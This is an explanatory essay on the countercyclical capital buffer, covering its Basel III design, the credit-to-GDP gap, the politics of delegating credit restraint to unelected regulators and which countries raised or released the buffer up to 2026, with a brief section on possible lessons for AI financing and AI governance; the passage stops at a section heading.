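# Did Financial Regulators Restrain Credit Booms? The Countercyclical Buffer Record and Its Lessons for AI

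## The punch bowl and the countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement for banks that regulators can raise when risks build up and release when losses arrive. Many countries adopted it after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It is a form of macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable rather than individual firms. The power to set the buffer went mostly to central banks and other expert bodies, in the hope that they would act against a credit boom while almost everyone else was enjoying it. Central bankers have long compared that job to taking away the punch bowl during a party, an image that comes from a 1955 speech.

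William McChesney Martin chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1951 to 1970. In his *Address before the New York Group of the Investment Bankers Association* (1955), he compared the Federal Reserve to a chaperone who had the punch bowl taken away "just when the party was really warming up". He attributed the comparison to an unnamed "writer" in the fuller passage, which the research firm Wrightson reproduces in *William McChesney Martin*. The Cato Institute's *Martin's Punch Bowl Speech* points out that Martin popularised the phrase but did not coin it.

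The passage concerned interest rates, not bank capital. The Federal Reserve had just raised its discount rate, the rate it charges banks that borrow from it, and Martin was defending the rise to people who disliked it. He told them that precautions against inflation would be futile unless they hurt a little. Elsewhere in the speech, he warned that asking too much of monetary policy would cause it to fail and discredit it. Martin himself later gave way to easier money after clashes with Presidents Johnson and Nixon, and OMFIF's *The Bulletin, March 2022* (2022) describes his legacy as a cautionary tale for today's central bankers.

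### How a credit boom ends, and what capital does

A credit boom sustains itself for a time. Lenders offer more loans, borrowers use the money to buy houses, offices or companies, and prices rise. Higher prices make the next loan look safer because its collateral has gained value. Defaults stay low because borrowers in difficulty can sell at a profit or refinance. At some point prices stop rising, perhaps for a small reason, and borrowers who had counted on a sale or a new loan cannot pay, leaving lenders with the losses.

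How much harm follows depends largely on bank capital, because losses fall on capital first. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits rather than from depositors and other creditors, and the bank lends it out like the rest of its money. Regulators state capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each of the bank's assets in proportion to its estimated risk.

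Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, all counted in full, and must hold capital equal to 8% of them. It has $8 of capital and owes $92. Loans worth $4 go bad, leaving $4 of capital against $96 of loans, or about 4.2%. In a crisis, investors often will not put in new money. Without it, the quick way back to 8% is for the bank to cut its loans by $46, to $50.

One bank can shrink like this without much harm to anyone else. But when every bank calls in loans and sells assets at once, sound businesses lose credit, asset prices fall further, and the banks take new losses. A supervisor who looks at banks one at a time can miss this, because each bank is acting prudently. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standard for the buffer. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010)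 goes beyond the survival of individual banks and calls for the banking sector as a whole to have enough capital to keep lending through a period of stress without anyone doubting its solvency.

Monetary policy differs from both kinds of bank regulation. A central bank sets interest rates mainly to steer inflation and output, and raising them affects every borrower, including those with no part in the boom. A rate rise may also come too late or not at all, since inflation can stay low while credit grows rapidly. Macroprudential tools act on lenders' balance sheets or on the terms of particular loans. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, note that some of these tools target particular asset classes and so can look like decisions about who gets credit, whereas people generally regard monetary policy as neutral in this respect.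 A financial regulator's success is also harder to measure than a central bank's, because there is no figure comparable to the inflation rate for crises that did not happen.

The leaders of the G20 group of large economies called for a new tool when they met in London in April 2009. In their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), they asked standard setters to require banks to "build buffers of resources in good times" and draw them down in bad ones. They left the international minimum for capital unchanged until recovery was sure, and said that banks' existing buffers should be free to fall in the meantime so that lending could continue. Central bank governors and heads of supervision agreed the wider package, Basel III, in July and September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed it that November (Basel Committee, 2010). The countercyclical buffer began to phase in on 1 January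 2016 and took full effect on 1 January 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee guiding principles for operationalisation of sectoral countercyclical capital buffers* (2019).

### From decision to release

The countercyclical buffer adds to two other capital requirements. The Basel Committee requires every bank to hold common equity, the most loss-absorbing form of capital, equal to at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets at all times. A capital conservation buffer adds 2.5% and does not vary with the cycle. The countercyclical buffer ranges from zero to 2.5%, so at its usual maximum a bank needs 9.5% in common equity, before any surcharge for very large banks.

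Each country chooses who sets its buffer. Edge and Liang found that the central bank most often has the authority, followed by a separate bank regulator. In a few countries, the finance ministry sets it, or a financial stability committee made up of the central bank, bank supervisors and usually the finance ministry. The Basel guidance says the authority should review the evidence at least every quarter and explain its thinking in public at least once a year. The original design assumed a buffer of zero in ordinary times, though some authorities have since chosen a positive neutral rate, which applies even before anyone has diagnosed a boom. The Basel Committee also expected countries to use the buffer infrequently. A long run of zeros therefore does not by itself prove that a regulator failed, because there may have been no boom to act on.

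An authority announces an increase in the buffer rate up to 12 months before it takes effect, so that banks have time to retain profits or issue shares. The delay makes the decision harder for the authority, which has to act about a year before the credit cycle turns, when the evidence is weaker than it will be later. National rules can shorten the notice. The Federal Reserve (2016), for instance, gives banks 12 months unless its Board sets an earlier date.

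The rate then applies to loans made in that country, whoever makes them. A bank that lends across borders holds a weighted average of the buffers in its borrowers' countries. If 60% of its relevant exposures are in a country with a 1% buffer and 40% are in a country with a 2% buffer, its own buffer is 1.4%. Foreign supervisors must enforce the host country's rate on their own banks, up to 2.5%, and may demand more but not less. Without this reciprocity, foreign banks could take over the lending that domestic banks gave up, and the country that tightened would put its own banks at a disadvantage for little gain. A country may set a rate above 2.5% for its own banks, but other countries need not enforce the excess.

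A bank that falls short of the buffer keeps its licence and has not broken the minimum requirement, but it faces the limits in the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, which also apply to the conservation buffer. Edge and Liang describe these as restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses. The deeper the shortfall, the larger the share of its earnings the bank must keep. The penalty thus falls on shareholders and managers, and the retained earnings rebuild the bank's capital.

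The authority can cut the buffer rate with immediate effect, and the Basel guidance urges it to do so promptly when stress hits, because credit growth figures tend to lag behind the stress. If risks fade without a crisis, the authority can lower the buffer gradually. It should also say how long it expects the lower rate to last, since a bank that fears a quick reversal will hold on to the capital instead of lending more. Banks can use the freed capital without formal restrictions, although a supervisor can still stop them from paying it out to shareholders if that would be imprudent.

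The small bank from the earlier example shows why an authority would release the buffer. With a buffer of 2.5 points on top of its 8% requirement, the bank starts with $10.50 of capital against $100 of loans. If it then loses $2.50 on those loans, it has $8 against $97.50, or 8.2%. If the authority releases the buffer, the bank meets its requirement and can keep lending. If not, the bank must either accept limits on its payouts or, to get back to 10.5% by shrinking alone, cut its loans to about $76.

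### Resilience and restraint

The buffer could serve two aims: resilience, which means that banks can absorb the losses when a boom ends, and restraint, which means slowing the boom itself, as Martin's chaperone did. The Basel Committee's primary aim is resilience, and it calls any slowing of credit a "positive side benefit". Its guidance adds that authorities should not use the buffer to manage economic cycles or asset prices. The Federal Reserve's 2016 statement puts the aims in much the same order, saying that the buffer increases the resilience of the financial system and "could also help moderate fluctuations in the supply of credit". Strictly speaking, the punch bowl is therefore a poor metaphor for the buffer, which is meant mainly to help banks withstand the end of a boom.

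The buffer should restrain lending by making loans more expensive. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a loan backed by more capital costs the bank more to fund, and the bank may pass that cost on to the borrower. A buffer at its full 2.5% replaces $2.50 of debt with $2.50 of equity behind each $100 loan. If shareholders want 10% a year and lenders 4%, the extra cost is roughly 15 cents a year, or 0.15 percentage points on the loan. That is less than a quarter-point rise in interest rates, and a borrower who expects house prices to climb 10% in a year will hardly notice it. The effect could be larger where banks cannot easily raise capital and ration their lending instead. It could also be close to zero where banks already hold more capital than required, because the buffer would then mainly stop them from paying out the surplus.

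An authority can therefore achieve one aim without the other. Banks may enter a crash with plenty of capital even if nobody slowed the boom. Resilience can be seen only in a downturn, while restraint should be visible in lending and prices during the boom.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

Regulators who must tighten before a credit boom ends need some sign that one is under way. The Basel Committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. The Committee counts all debt of households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from non-bank lenders or from abroad, because it reasoned that a credit bust can hurt banks even when others did most of the lending. It excludes government debt and lending between financial firms.

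The credit gap was chosen after Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared candidate indicators. Property and share prices rose above trend during build-ups but fell back well before banks were in trouble, so relying on them would have released the buffer too soon. Bank profits were a good warning sign in the United States and Britain before the 2008 crisis but a poor one in most other episodes. Low loan losses did not distinguish mild expansions from extreme ones. Using credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, would have produced a bigger buffer before the US recession of 2001 than before the more serious strains around 1990. The credit gap performed best, and it tended to rise smoothly before the worst crises.

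The guide turns the gap into a buffer rate with a simple rule:

- gap of 2 percentage points or less: buffer of zero
- gap between 2 and 10 points: buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8
- gap of 10 points or more: buffer of 2.5%

If a country's private credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points, halfway between the two thresholds, and the guide gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets that lends only in that country would need another $6.25 billion of capital. At a gap of 10 points, it would need $12.5 billion. The buffer applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, as the Basel Committee notes in its current guidelines, even if regulators are worried about only one kind of loan. A sectoral buffer applies to a single segment, such as home loans.

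Everything here hangs on the trend, and nobody can observe a trend directly. The guide estimates it with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that draws a smooth line through a bumpy series. If y is the actual ratio in each quarter and τ the trend, the filter picks the values of τ that minimise

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises a trend that bends. The number λ sets the balance between them. Economists use 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data, while the Basel guide uses 400,000, which makes the trend much smoother. By the usual scaling rule, this assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. The filter is also one-sided, so it estimates the trend for each quarter using only data up to that quarter, as a regulator would have to.

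The main criticism of the gap is that the filter bases the trend only on the ratio's past values, without measuring how much debt an economy can bear. Its estimates are also least reliable at the end of the series, where regulators need them most. A long boom pulls the trend up, so excess credit comes to look normal, and after a bust the trend can stay high for years. Suppose a boom has raised the trend to 150% of GDP and a crash then cuts the ratio to 130%. If the trend stayed at 150%, the ratio would have to rise by 22 percentage points before the guide indicated any buffer, so a fair-sized new boom could develop without triggering one.

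A fall in GDP can also raise the buffer guide, because GDP is the denominator of the credit ratio. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 149%, the gap is 1 point and the guide gives a buffer of zero. If GDP then falls by 5% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to about 158%. Unless the trend moves too, the guide now gives a buffer of roughly 2.2%, in the middle of a recession. The fixed thresholds also represent different amounts of credit growth in different countries. Two points of GDP is a 5% rise in credit where the ratio is 40%, but only a 1% rise where it is 200%.

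The Basel Committee conceded much of this from the start. Its guidance says that the calculated trend "does not capture turning points well", warns against following the guide when GDP is falling, and notes that statisticians later revise both credit and GDP figures. The Committee therefore left room for judgement. Authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but they should also consider asset prices, borrowers' ability to pay and other evidence, and they may set a higher or lower rate if they explain why. This is a sensible way to handle a noisy signal, but it means that no formula forces a regulator to tighten, and a regulator who would prefer to wait can usually find a respectable reason in the data.

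### Two senses in which the record bears on AI

The buffer's record could hold lessons for AI in two senses. The first concerns how AI is financed. Spending on data centres, chips and AI companies has grown very fast, and some of the money is borrowed. Regulators could use the buffer or similar tools to restrain that lending, or at least to ensure that banks can survive losses on it. The credit-to-GDP gap would include bonds that technology companies sell to pay for data centres, but not the shares they issue or the profits they reinvest. The second sense concerns whether a legislature should give an independent body the power to slow or stop the development of AI systems. Bank capital has no direct part in that question, and the relevant lesson, if there is one, is whether experts given an unpopular power use it.

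## Why politicians delegate restraint and why the delegate may not act

A government benefits from a credit boom while it lasts, because employment and tax revenue rise and more voters can buy a house. If a crisis follows, it may fall on a successor. A government that tightens credit therefore gives up some of these gains for a benefit that others will receive. This is the main argument for giving the decision to someone who does not have to win elections.

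As an invented example, suppose that tightening costs 0.2% of GDP a year and lowers the yearly chance of a crisis from 4% to 3%, and that a crisis costs 30% of GDP. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.3% of GDP a year, a net gain to the country of 0.1%. But a government that expects to be out of office when the losses arrive may give them only half weight. It then values the benefit at 0.15%, less than the 0.2% cost, and decides not to tighten. With these figures, any government that gives later losses less than two-thirds of their true weight will make the same choice.

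The assumed cost is close to a real estimate. In *Is the Financial System Sufficiently Resilient?* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites a 2010 estimate by an official modelling group. The group estimated that raising banks' capital ratios by one percentage point would lower GDP by 0.21%, or by 0.34% if monetary policy did not respond. At 0.34%, tightening in the example would be a mistake even for a government that gave the future as much weight as the present. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether a government that refuses to tighten is short-sighted or has a higher estimate of the cost.

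### Which tasks suit officials

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini formally model the choice between politicians and senior officials as decision-makers. They assume that the two differ only in their goals. Politicians want to do well enough to be re-elected and gain nothing from doing better than that. Officials want professional peers and future employers to think highly of their ability, so they benefit from every improvement in the result.

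In the model, a result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the total. Where ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the official works harder to produce one. The politician works less hard, because re-election then depends more on talent, which effort cannot change. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are suited to technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or in which nobody knows beforehand whether the person doing them has the skill. They add that professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can.

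Setting bank capital looks like such a task until one considers luck. In the model, the strength of the official's incentive is

variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of luck)

If luck accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in results, observers give the official only a tenth of the credit for a good result. Luck weakens the politician's incentive too, and Alesina and Tabellini find that it gives no general reason to prefer one over the other. But their formulas imply that if luck's share rises from zero to nine-tenths, with the spread of ability unchanged, the official's incentive falls by 90% and the politician's by about 68%. Whether a country has a financial crisis during one official's term surely depends a great deal on luck.

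Politicians will not, however, delegate tasks that mainly divide gains and losses among voters, because the power to divide them wins elections. Alesina and Tabellini imagine a cake to be divided among three voters. A politician needs only two of them, and so gives each of those two half and the third nothing. Voters who did not know which group they would be in might well prefer an official instructed to divide the cake fairly.

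An earlier version, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), adds criteria that conflict when applied to the buffer. Politicians do better where a policy has to fit with other policies and where somebody must compensate the losers, as in much of housing finance. The case for politicians weakens where small, powerful groups such as banks have a lot at stake, and where there is a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that a policymaker who sincerely promises one thing will later have good reason to do another. A minister who promises in a quiet year to restrain the next boom faces this problem.

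Politicians do not necessarily delegate the tasks they should. In a separate paper, Alesina and Tabellini observe that politicians keep control of trade policy, which attracts campaign contributions, and delegate monetary policy, which is risky, to central banks that often serve as scapegoats.

### Delegation as a signal to voters

The financial stability committees set up after 2008 are hard to explain by the view that politicians delegate to get better decisions, because the crisis had just damaged the reputation of the experts who were to receive the new powers. In American polls, the net share of people who thought the Federal Reserve was doing a good job fell from 33% in 2003 to 8% in July 2009. Lombardi and Moschella (2016), in *The symbolic politics of delegation*, looked for an explanation in the legislative debates over three new bodies: the US Financial Stability Oversight Council,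 the European Systemic Risk Board and the UK Financial Policy Committee.

Lombardi and Moschella found plenty of talk about expertise and credibility, as the standard account would predict. Politicians in all three places also repeatedly complained that, before the crisis, nobody had been responsible for the financial system as a whole. A new committee was a quick way to show voters that this had changed. The British minister Mark Hoban promised that no one would again "ask who's in charge and get no answer". Lombardi and Moschella call this symbolic delegation. It differs from the search for a scapegoat because the politicians wanted credit for creating the new body.

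If politicians delegate for functional reasons, Edge and Liang expect them to give the new body strong powers and expect policy to improve. If the motive is symbolic, Edge and Liang make no clear prediction about the body's powers but expect it to have little or no influence on policy.

The three bodies received very different powers. The American council and the European board can issue recommendations, and the regulators who receive them must comply or explain why not. The British committee can also direct regulators to act. An EU official told Lombardi and Moschella that the European board's only true power was to collect data. They accept that their argument does not explain these differences, which they attribute to national politics, such as Congress's distrust of the Federal Reserve.

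A wider count also fits the functional account poorly. *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (Edge and Liang, 2019) found that the number of financial stability committees across 58 countries rose from 11 in 2008 to 47 in 2018. Only three of the 47 could use countercyclical tools themselves, and another ten could tell a regulator to follow their recommendations or explain why it had not. The other 34 could at most give warnings and advice.

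This is weaker evidence for symbolism than it may seem, because the symbolic account makes no clear prediction about committees' powers and so is hard to contradict by counting them. Governments can also have other reasons to set up a weak committee. Edge and Liang found committees more often in larger countries and in those where the central bank did not also supervise banks, which suggests that governments wanted help with coordination. Some may also have been wary of adding to the powers of a strong central bank. A country with a weak committee may also have a central bank that can set the buffer on its own, so the better test is whether countries with stronger committees went on to tighten more.

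### Inaction bias

Even regulators who don't face elections have reasons to delay tightening. Its drawbacks are visible immediately, while its benefits are uncertain, come later and are hard to see. The resulting tendency to wait is called inaction bias.

In the earlier example, an official with a five-year term who never tightens has about an 82% chance of finishing the term without a crisis, compared with about 86% for one who tightens throughout. Most of the time, an official who does nothing will leave office with the same clean record as one who acted, and with fewer enemies. The official who tightens still runs a 14% risk of a crisis, and will then seem to have imposed a cost for nothing. Evidence will not settle whether tightening reduced the risk, because it would take thousands of years of data to tell a 3% yearly chance of a crisis from a 4% one with any confidence.

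Each delay also looks cheap. On the same figures, waiting one more quarter costs the country an expected 0.025% of GDP. A regulator may think another round of data is worth that much, and can make the same argument three months later.

Regulators hear mostly from people who oppose tightening. Tucker points out that banks protest when a regulator tightens, but hardly anyone outside the industry can tell when it relaxes, because the rules are so detailed. He also notes that financial stability, unlike the environment, has no active lobby. He proposes that central bank staff publish a yearly list of every tightening and relaxation, including changes to stress-test models, and that an outside auditor check it. The list would make quiet loosening easier to spot, but it would help less with a failure to tighten, because there would be no change to record.

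A 2020 article published by the Cato Institute, building on Alesina and Tabellini, offers a more hopeful view. It argues that officials will stick to a mandate better than politicians if they earn professional esteem by fulfilling it and care about that esteem more than about popularity or their next job. This seems right, but it depends on peers being able to tell whether the official has fulfilled the mandate, and with crises they often cannot.

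### Why interest rates are an easier case

Central bank independence is the usual model for this kind of delegation. Among advanced economies, those with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. The theory is that politicians want to push unemployment below the level the economy can sustain, and can do so only by producing more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect the extra inflation and demand higher wages. The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs, so even a self-interested government can gain by giving up control of monetary policy.

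The same logic applies less clearly to credit. Edge and Liang note that the public may well expect politicians to be lax about a boom, but it is unclear whether this expectation would cancel out the jobs the boom brings. If it does not, laxity raises employment, at least for a while, and a government that delegates gives up that gain.

In *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, Müller (2019) gives three further reasons why independence may protect financial regulators less than it protects those who set interest rates, and then tests whether elections delay tightening.

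Financial regulators lack a clear target like the inflation rate, and they understand their tools less well than central banks understand interest rates. If a minister presses a central bank to cut rates while inflation is above target, someone is likely to point this out. A financial regulator who gives in to pressure can describe the decision as a judgement about risk, and may sincerely believe that it is.

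The losers are also easier to identify. Unlike a rise in interest rates, a limit on mortgages relative to income or house value shuts out particular people, many of them first-time buyers with small deposits, and they and their parents know it. *Implementing Borrower-Based Measures in the EU* (Durante, Milone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that authorities close to the election cycle may avoid such limits because of their social costs, or set them less strictly. According to Müller, Germany's parliament blocked income-based lending limits eight weeks before the 2017 election. The buffer is less exposed to this problem because no borrower can be sure it was the reason they were refused a loan.

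Finally, a government can offset what the regulator does. If a regulator caps mortgages at 90% of a home's value, the buyer of a €300,000 home needs a deposit of €30,000. A government grant of €15,000 halves the amount the buyer has to save, and the regulator can't prevent it. Müller gives the example of Ireland, where the government promised before the 2007 election, at the height of a housing boom, to cut stamp duty (a tax on house purchases) for first-time buyers. Such subsidies can undo restraint, but they do much less damage to resilience, because a bank that has raised more capital still has it.

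### What an unelected body may decide

Even if independence worked perfectly, there would remain the question of whether officials should have this power at all. Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, argues that a democracy should delegate a task only under four conditions:

- society has broadly settled what it wants
- legislators can state the objective reasonably clearly
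- delegation would go a good way towards solving a problem of commitment
- the agency would not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses

On the last condition, Tucker thinks legislators should not leave officials to choose who loses. Higher capital requirements will still hurt some people more than others, but legislators can accept that in advance when they create the power.

Tucker applies these conditions tool by tool. He thinks elected politicians should approve the basic standard of resilience, which is how much risk of a crisis the country will tolerate. A body well insulated from daily politics should adjust requirements as risks change, because ministers face both the commitment problem and the temptation not to act. He doubts that unelected officials should cap the size of individual mortgages, because that takes away a product that some households want and understand.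 It can also turn into regional policy, as when New Zealand designed measures specifically for Auckland. He prefers the Bank of England's 2014 approach, which limited the share of risky mortgages in each lender's portfolio without capping individual loans.

Tucker's conditions make restraint much harder to delegate than resilience. If a boom left households deep in debt but the banks could survive the bust, he would let the independent body warn ministers but not act. He argues that decisions about how much households and firms should borrow resemble fiscal policy and belong with elected governments, although he concedes that few countries have even discussed giving finance ministries the powers they would need. He goes further in his 2018 paper, arguing that nobody yet knows how to set a goal for dampening credit that is both worthwhile and possible to monitor, so to ask central banks to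 manage the credit cycle is "to make a case for ending the independence of central banks".

The two aims can be hard to separate in practice. A regulator who raises capital requirements on property loans to protect the banks may also cool the property market, and Tucker accepts this as a side effect. Much then depends on the regulator's stated reason. The distinction still matters for anyone who wants to use the buffer as a model for delegated restraint, because Tucker, a careful defender of independent financial regulators, would not give them the job of restraining credit booms.

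Other writers would bring elected politicians into the decisions. Edge and Liang cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 2010 that an unelected body would have too much power if it controlled all of interest rates, emergency lending and macroprudential regulation. Demekas, of the London School of Economics, would make politicians responsible for the goals, the division of tasks among agencies and any trade-offs between policies. Another, practical argument is that a finance ministry with a seat on the committee has less excuse for subsidising the borrowing the committee is trying to limit.

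Edge and Liang also describe a compromise that Ed Balls, a former British minister, and his co-authors proposed in 2018. A committee under the finance ministry would identify risks and set goals, and an independent central bank would choose how to use the tools. This copies the arrangement in countries where ministers set an inflation target and the central bank sets interest rates. The weak point is that the committee has the power to identify risks. A minister who chairs it can hold up tightening by doubting that there is a boom, whereas an inflation target stays in force even if the minister doubts that prices are rising.

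The International Monetary Fund has similarly warned that a prominent role for elected officials could delay action and compromise the independence of the regulators who sit with them. Many countries have accepted that risk. In Edge and Liang's count, the finance ministry chaired the stability committee more often than the central bank did.

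## Which countries raised the buffer, when and by how much

Most countries that could have used the buffer before the pandemic left it at zero. Of the 58 countries in Edge and Liang's sample, 55 had working rules for it, and only 14 of those had raised it by May 2019. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) found wider use in a richer and more European group. By the end of 2019, 15 of its 33 advanced economies had announced a positive rate, and eight of those had announced 2% or more. Three-quarters of the Basel Committee's 28 members, which include most of the world's largest economies, had never raised the buffer before the pandemic, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020).

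The 15 early users, and what each did when the pandemic arrived, were:

| Country | Who set the rate | First increase | Response in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Finance ministry | 2013 | Partial cut from 2.5% |
| Sweden | Bank regulator | 2014 | 2.5% to zero |
| Czechia | Central bank | 2015 | Two cuts, to 0.5% |
| Hong Kong | Central bank | 2015 | Partial cut from 2% |
| Iceland | Bank regulator | 2016 | Cut to zero |
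| Slovakia | Central bank | 2016 | Partial cut |
| Lithuania | Central bank | 2017 | Cut to zero |
| United Kingdom | Stability committee | 2017 | 1% to zero |
| Bulgaria | Central bank | 2018 | Partial cut |
| Denmark | Government | 2018 | Cut to zero |
| France | Stability committee | 2018 | Cut to zero |
| Ireland | Central bank | 2018 | 1% to zero |
| Luxembourg | Bank regulator | 2018 | No cut by August |
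| Belgium | Central bank | 2019 | Cut to zero |
| Germany | Bank regulator | 2019 | Cut to zero |

Norway and Sweden acted before the international timetable began in 2016. Norway's finance ministry set the rate on the advice of the central bank, which published its recommendation, so anyone could see when the ministry departed from it. Under Norwegian rules, the rate should not fall automatically when credit growth slows, because the risk of a sharp downturn may still be high.

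Hong Kong's monetary authority built its own calculator for the buffer. One part computes a figure from the credit gap and a similar gap for property prices relative to rents. Another part sets a ceiling, which falls when banks charge each other more for short-term loans or when more loans go bad. The suggested buffer is the lower of the two, so it drops under stress even if credit is still far above trend.

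Norway, Sweden and Hong Kong all reached 2.5%, and no authority had gone higher when the Basel Committee published *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* in 2024. Hong Kong's rules allowed a higher rate only after the authority had waited six months at 2.5%, found that credit growth had not slowed much, and judged that the wider risks called for more. The authority instead cut the rate to 2% in late 2019 as the economy weakened.

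Few of these authorities were trying to slow lending. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Hong Kong, Sweden and the United Kingdom explicitly ruled out using the buffer for that purpose, while France made it a secondary goal. Most of the early increases were therefore meant to make banks more resilient, and they provide little evidence about whether an expert body will deliberately stop a boom.

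### The releases of 2020

Fourteen of the 15 early users cut their rates in 2020, nine of them to zero. Most of the countries that went to zero had small buffers, and most of those with larger buffers released only part of them. Sweden was the main exception, cutting its rate from 2.5% to zero. That freed capital equal to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in the country, compared with 1% in Ireland, which cut its rate from 1% to zero. The other 18 countries in Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey had never raised the buffer, so they had nothing to release.

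The Czech central bank cut its rate to 1% in March and 0.5% in June. It kept the remaining 0.5% because it expected banks' surplus capital to cover their losses and wanted room for another cut if the outlook worsened. Slovakia put off its decision until the main local banks had settled their dividends, since capital paid out to shareholders can't support lending. Germany tried to assure banks that the relief would last. The *General Administrative Act regarding a decrease in the domestic countercyclical capital buffer* (2020), issued by the financial regulator, BaFin, cut the rate to zero from 1 April, to stay there until at least the end of the year.

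The RBA pointed out that these cuts were not a response to the risks that had led regulators to raise the buffer. Regulators had been worried about credit and property, but the pandemic caused the downturn. The cuts therefore show which countries had a buffer to release, but they are not evidence that those countries had correctly identified a dangerous boom.

Some countries counted as inactive in the tally had other capital buffers to release. Canada kept its countercyclical buffer at zero but had a separate "domestic stability buffer" for its largest banks, which it cut from 2.25% to 1% in March 2020. The Netherlands lowered its systemic risk buffer, which had been 3% for its three largest banks. This buffer is an EU requirement for risks that other buffers do not cover. Estonia removed its 1% systemic risk buffer.

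### The increases since 2021

Use of the buffer spread quickly after the pandemic, especially in Europe. By 31 March 2026, 25 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had a positive rate in force or announced, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Annual Report 2025*. That was almost double the 13 early users in the area. The capital that euro area banks had to hold for the buffer rose by €82.4 billion between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

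The table gives the main positive neutral rates and the latest European increases, with the date from which banks must meet them.

| Country | Rate | Applies from | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1% | December 2022 | Neutral level |
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 | Neutral level |
| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 | Neutral level |
| United Kingdom | 2% | July 2023 | Neutral level |
| Lithuania | 1% | October 2023 | Neutral level |
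| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 | Neutral level |
| Ireland | 1.5% | June 2024 | Neutral level |
| Slovenia | 1% | January 2025 | Neutral level |
| Latvia | 1% | June 2025 | Neutral level |
| Hungary | 1% | July 2025 | Neutral level |
| Belgium | 1.25% | Third quarter of 2026 | Cyclical risk |
| Poland | 2% | September 2026 | Neutral level |
| Greece | 0.5% | October 2026 | Neutral level |
| Spain | 1% | October 2026 | Neutral level |
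| Croatia | 2% | January 2027 | Cyclical risk |
| Bulgaria | 2.25% | Second quarter of 2027 | Cyclical risk |

Cyprus also raised its rate to 1.5%, citing rising cyclical risk. Outside Europe, the Philippine central bank approved a positive neutral rate in May 2026 in its *Framework for the Operationalization of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer (CCyB)* (2026), while Hong Kong cut its rate from 1% to 0.5% in October 2024. Switzerland's rate depends on which buffer one counts. The Swiss National Bank's *Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2026) gives a general rate of zero but 2.5% on home loans.

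Many recent increases were not responses to a boom. Of the seven European countries that announced increases in the year to March 2026, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus cited cyclical risk. Greece, Poland and Spain were moving to their chosen neutral levels, and the Greek authority described cyclical risks as limited. The European Central Bank (2025) called the euro area's financial cycle "significantly subdued". A regulator that raises requirements in such conditions, while banks are profitable, faces much less resistance than one that does so at the height of a property boom.

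Raising the buffer does not always raise total capital requirements. When Belgium announced its 1.25% rate, it also dropped a separate 6% requirement on home loans held by banks that use their own risk models. For a bank with a fifth of its risk-weighted assets in such loans, that requirement had equalled 1.2% of its total risk-weighted assets, almost as much as the new buffer.

### Decisions compared with the Basel guide

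Authorities seldom set the rate that the Basel guide gave. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer compared announced rates with the guide from early 2014 to early 2020. Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania and the United Kingdom set positive rates when credit was far below trend and the guide gave zero. Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Hong Kong and Sweden at some point set rates below the guide's. Decisions matched the guide in only a few cases, mostly early in the build-up, and even then the authorities gave more weight to other evidence.

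*Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. The average credit gap was −7.9% in countries using the buffer and −6.3% in those that were not, so the users appeared to need it slightly less. Faster credit growth made an increase in the buffer much more likely, while the gap had no significant effect. One reason is that in many countries the boom before 2008 had inflated the trend used to calculate the gap.

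Slovakia shows how large the distortion can be. Its credit ratio was 89% of GDP in figures dated 31 March 2026, and its gap was −12.3 points, which implies a trend of about 101%. With that trend, credit would have to rise by more than 14 points of GDP before the buffer guide rose above zero. NBS, the Slovak central bank, publishes the figure with a note that it is not currently meaningful for setting the rate because the data series is too short.

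Many authorities have adapted the gap to their own circumstances. About half of those in Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey also calculate a gap with a narrower measure of credit, usually bank loans alone. Norway leaves oil and gas out of both credit and GDP. Germany adjusts the credit-to-GDP ratio so that a fall in GDP cannot by itself widen the gap. Hungary's buffer guide starts at a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 2. Slovakia and Czechia rely more on broad indices of the financial cycle.

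### When a zero counts as a failure

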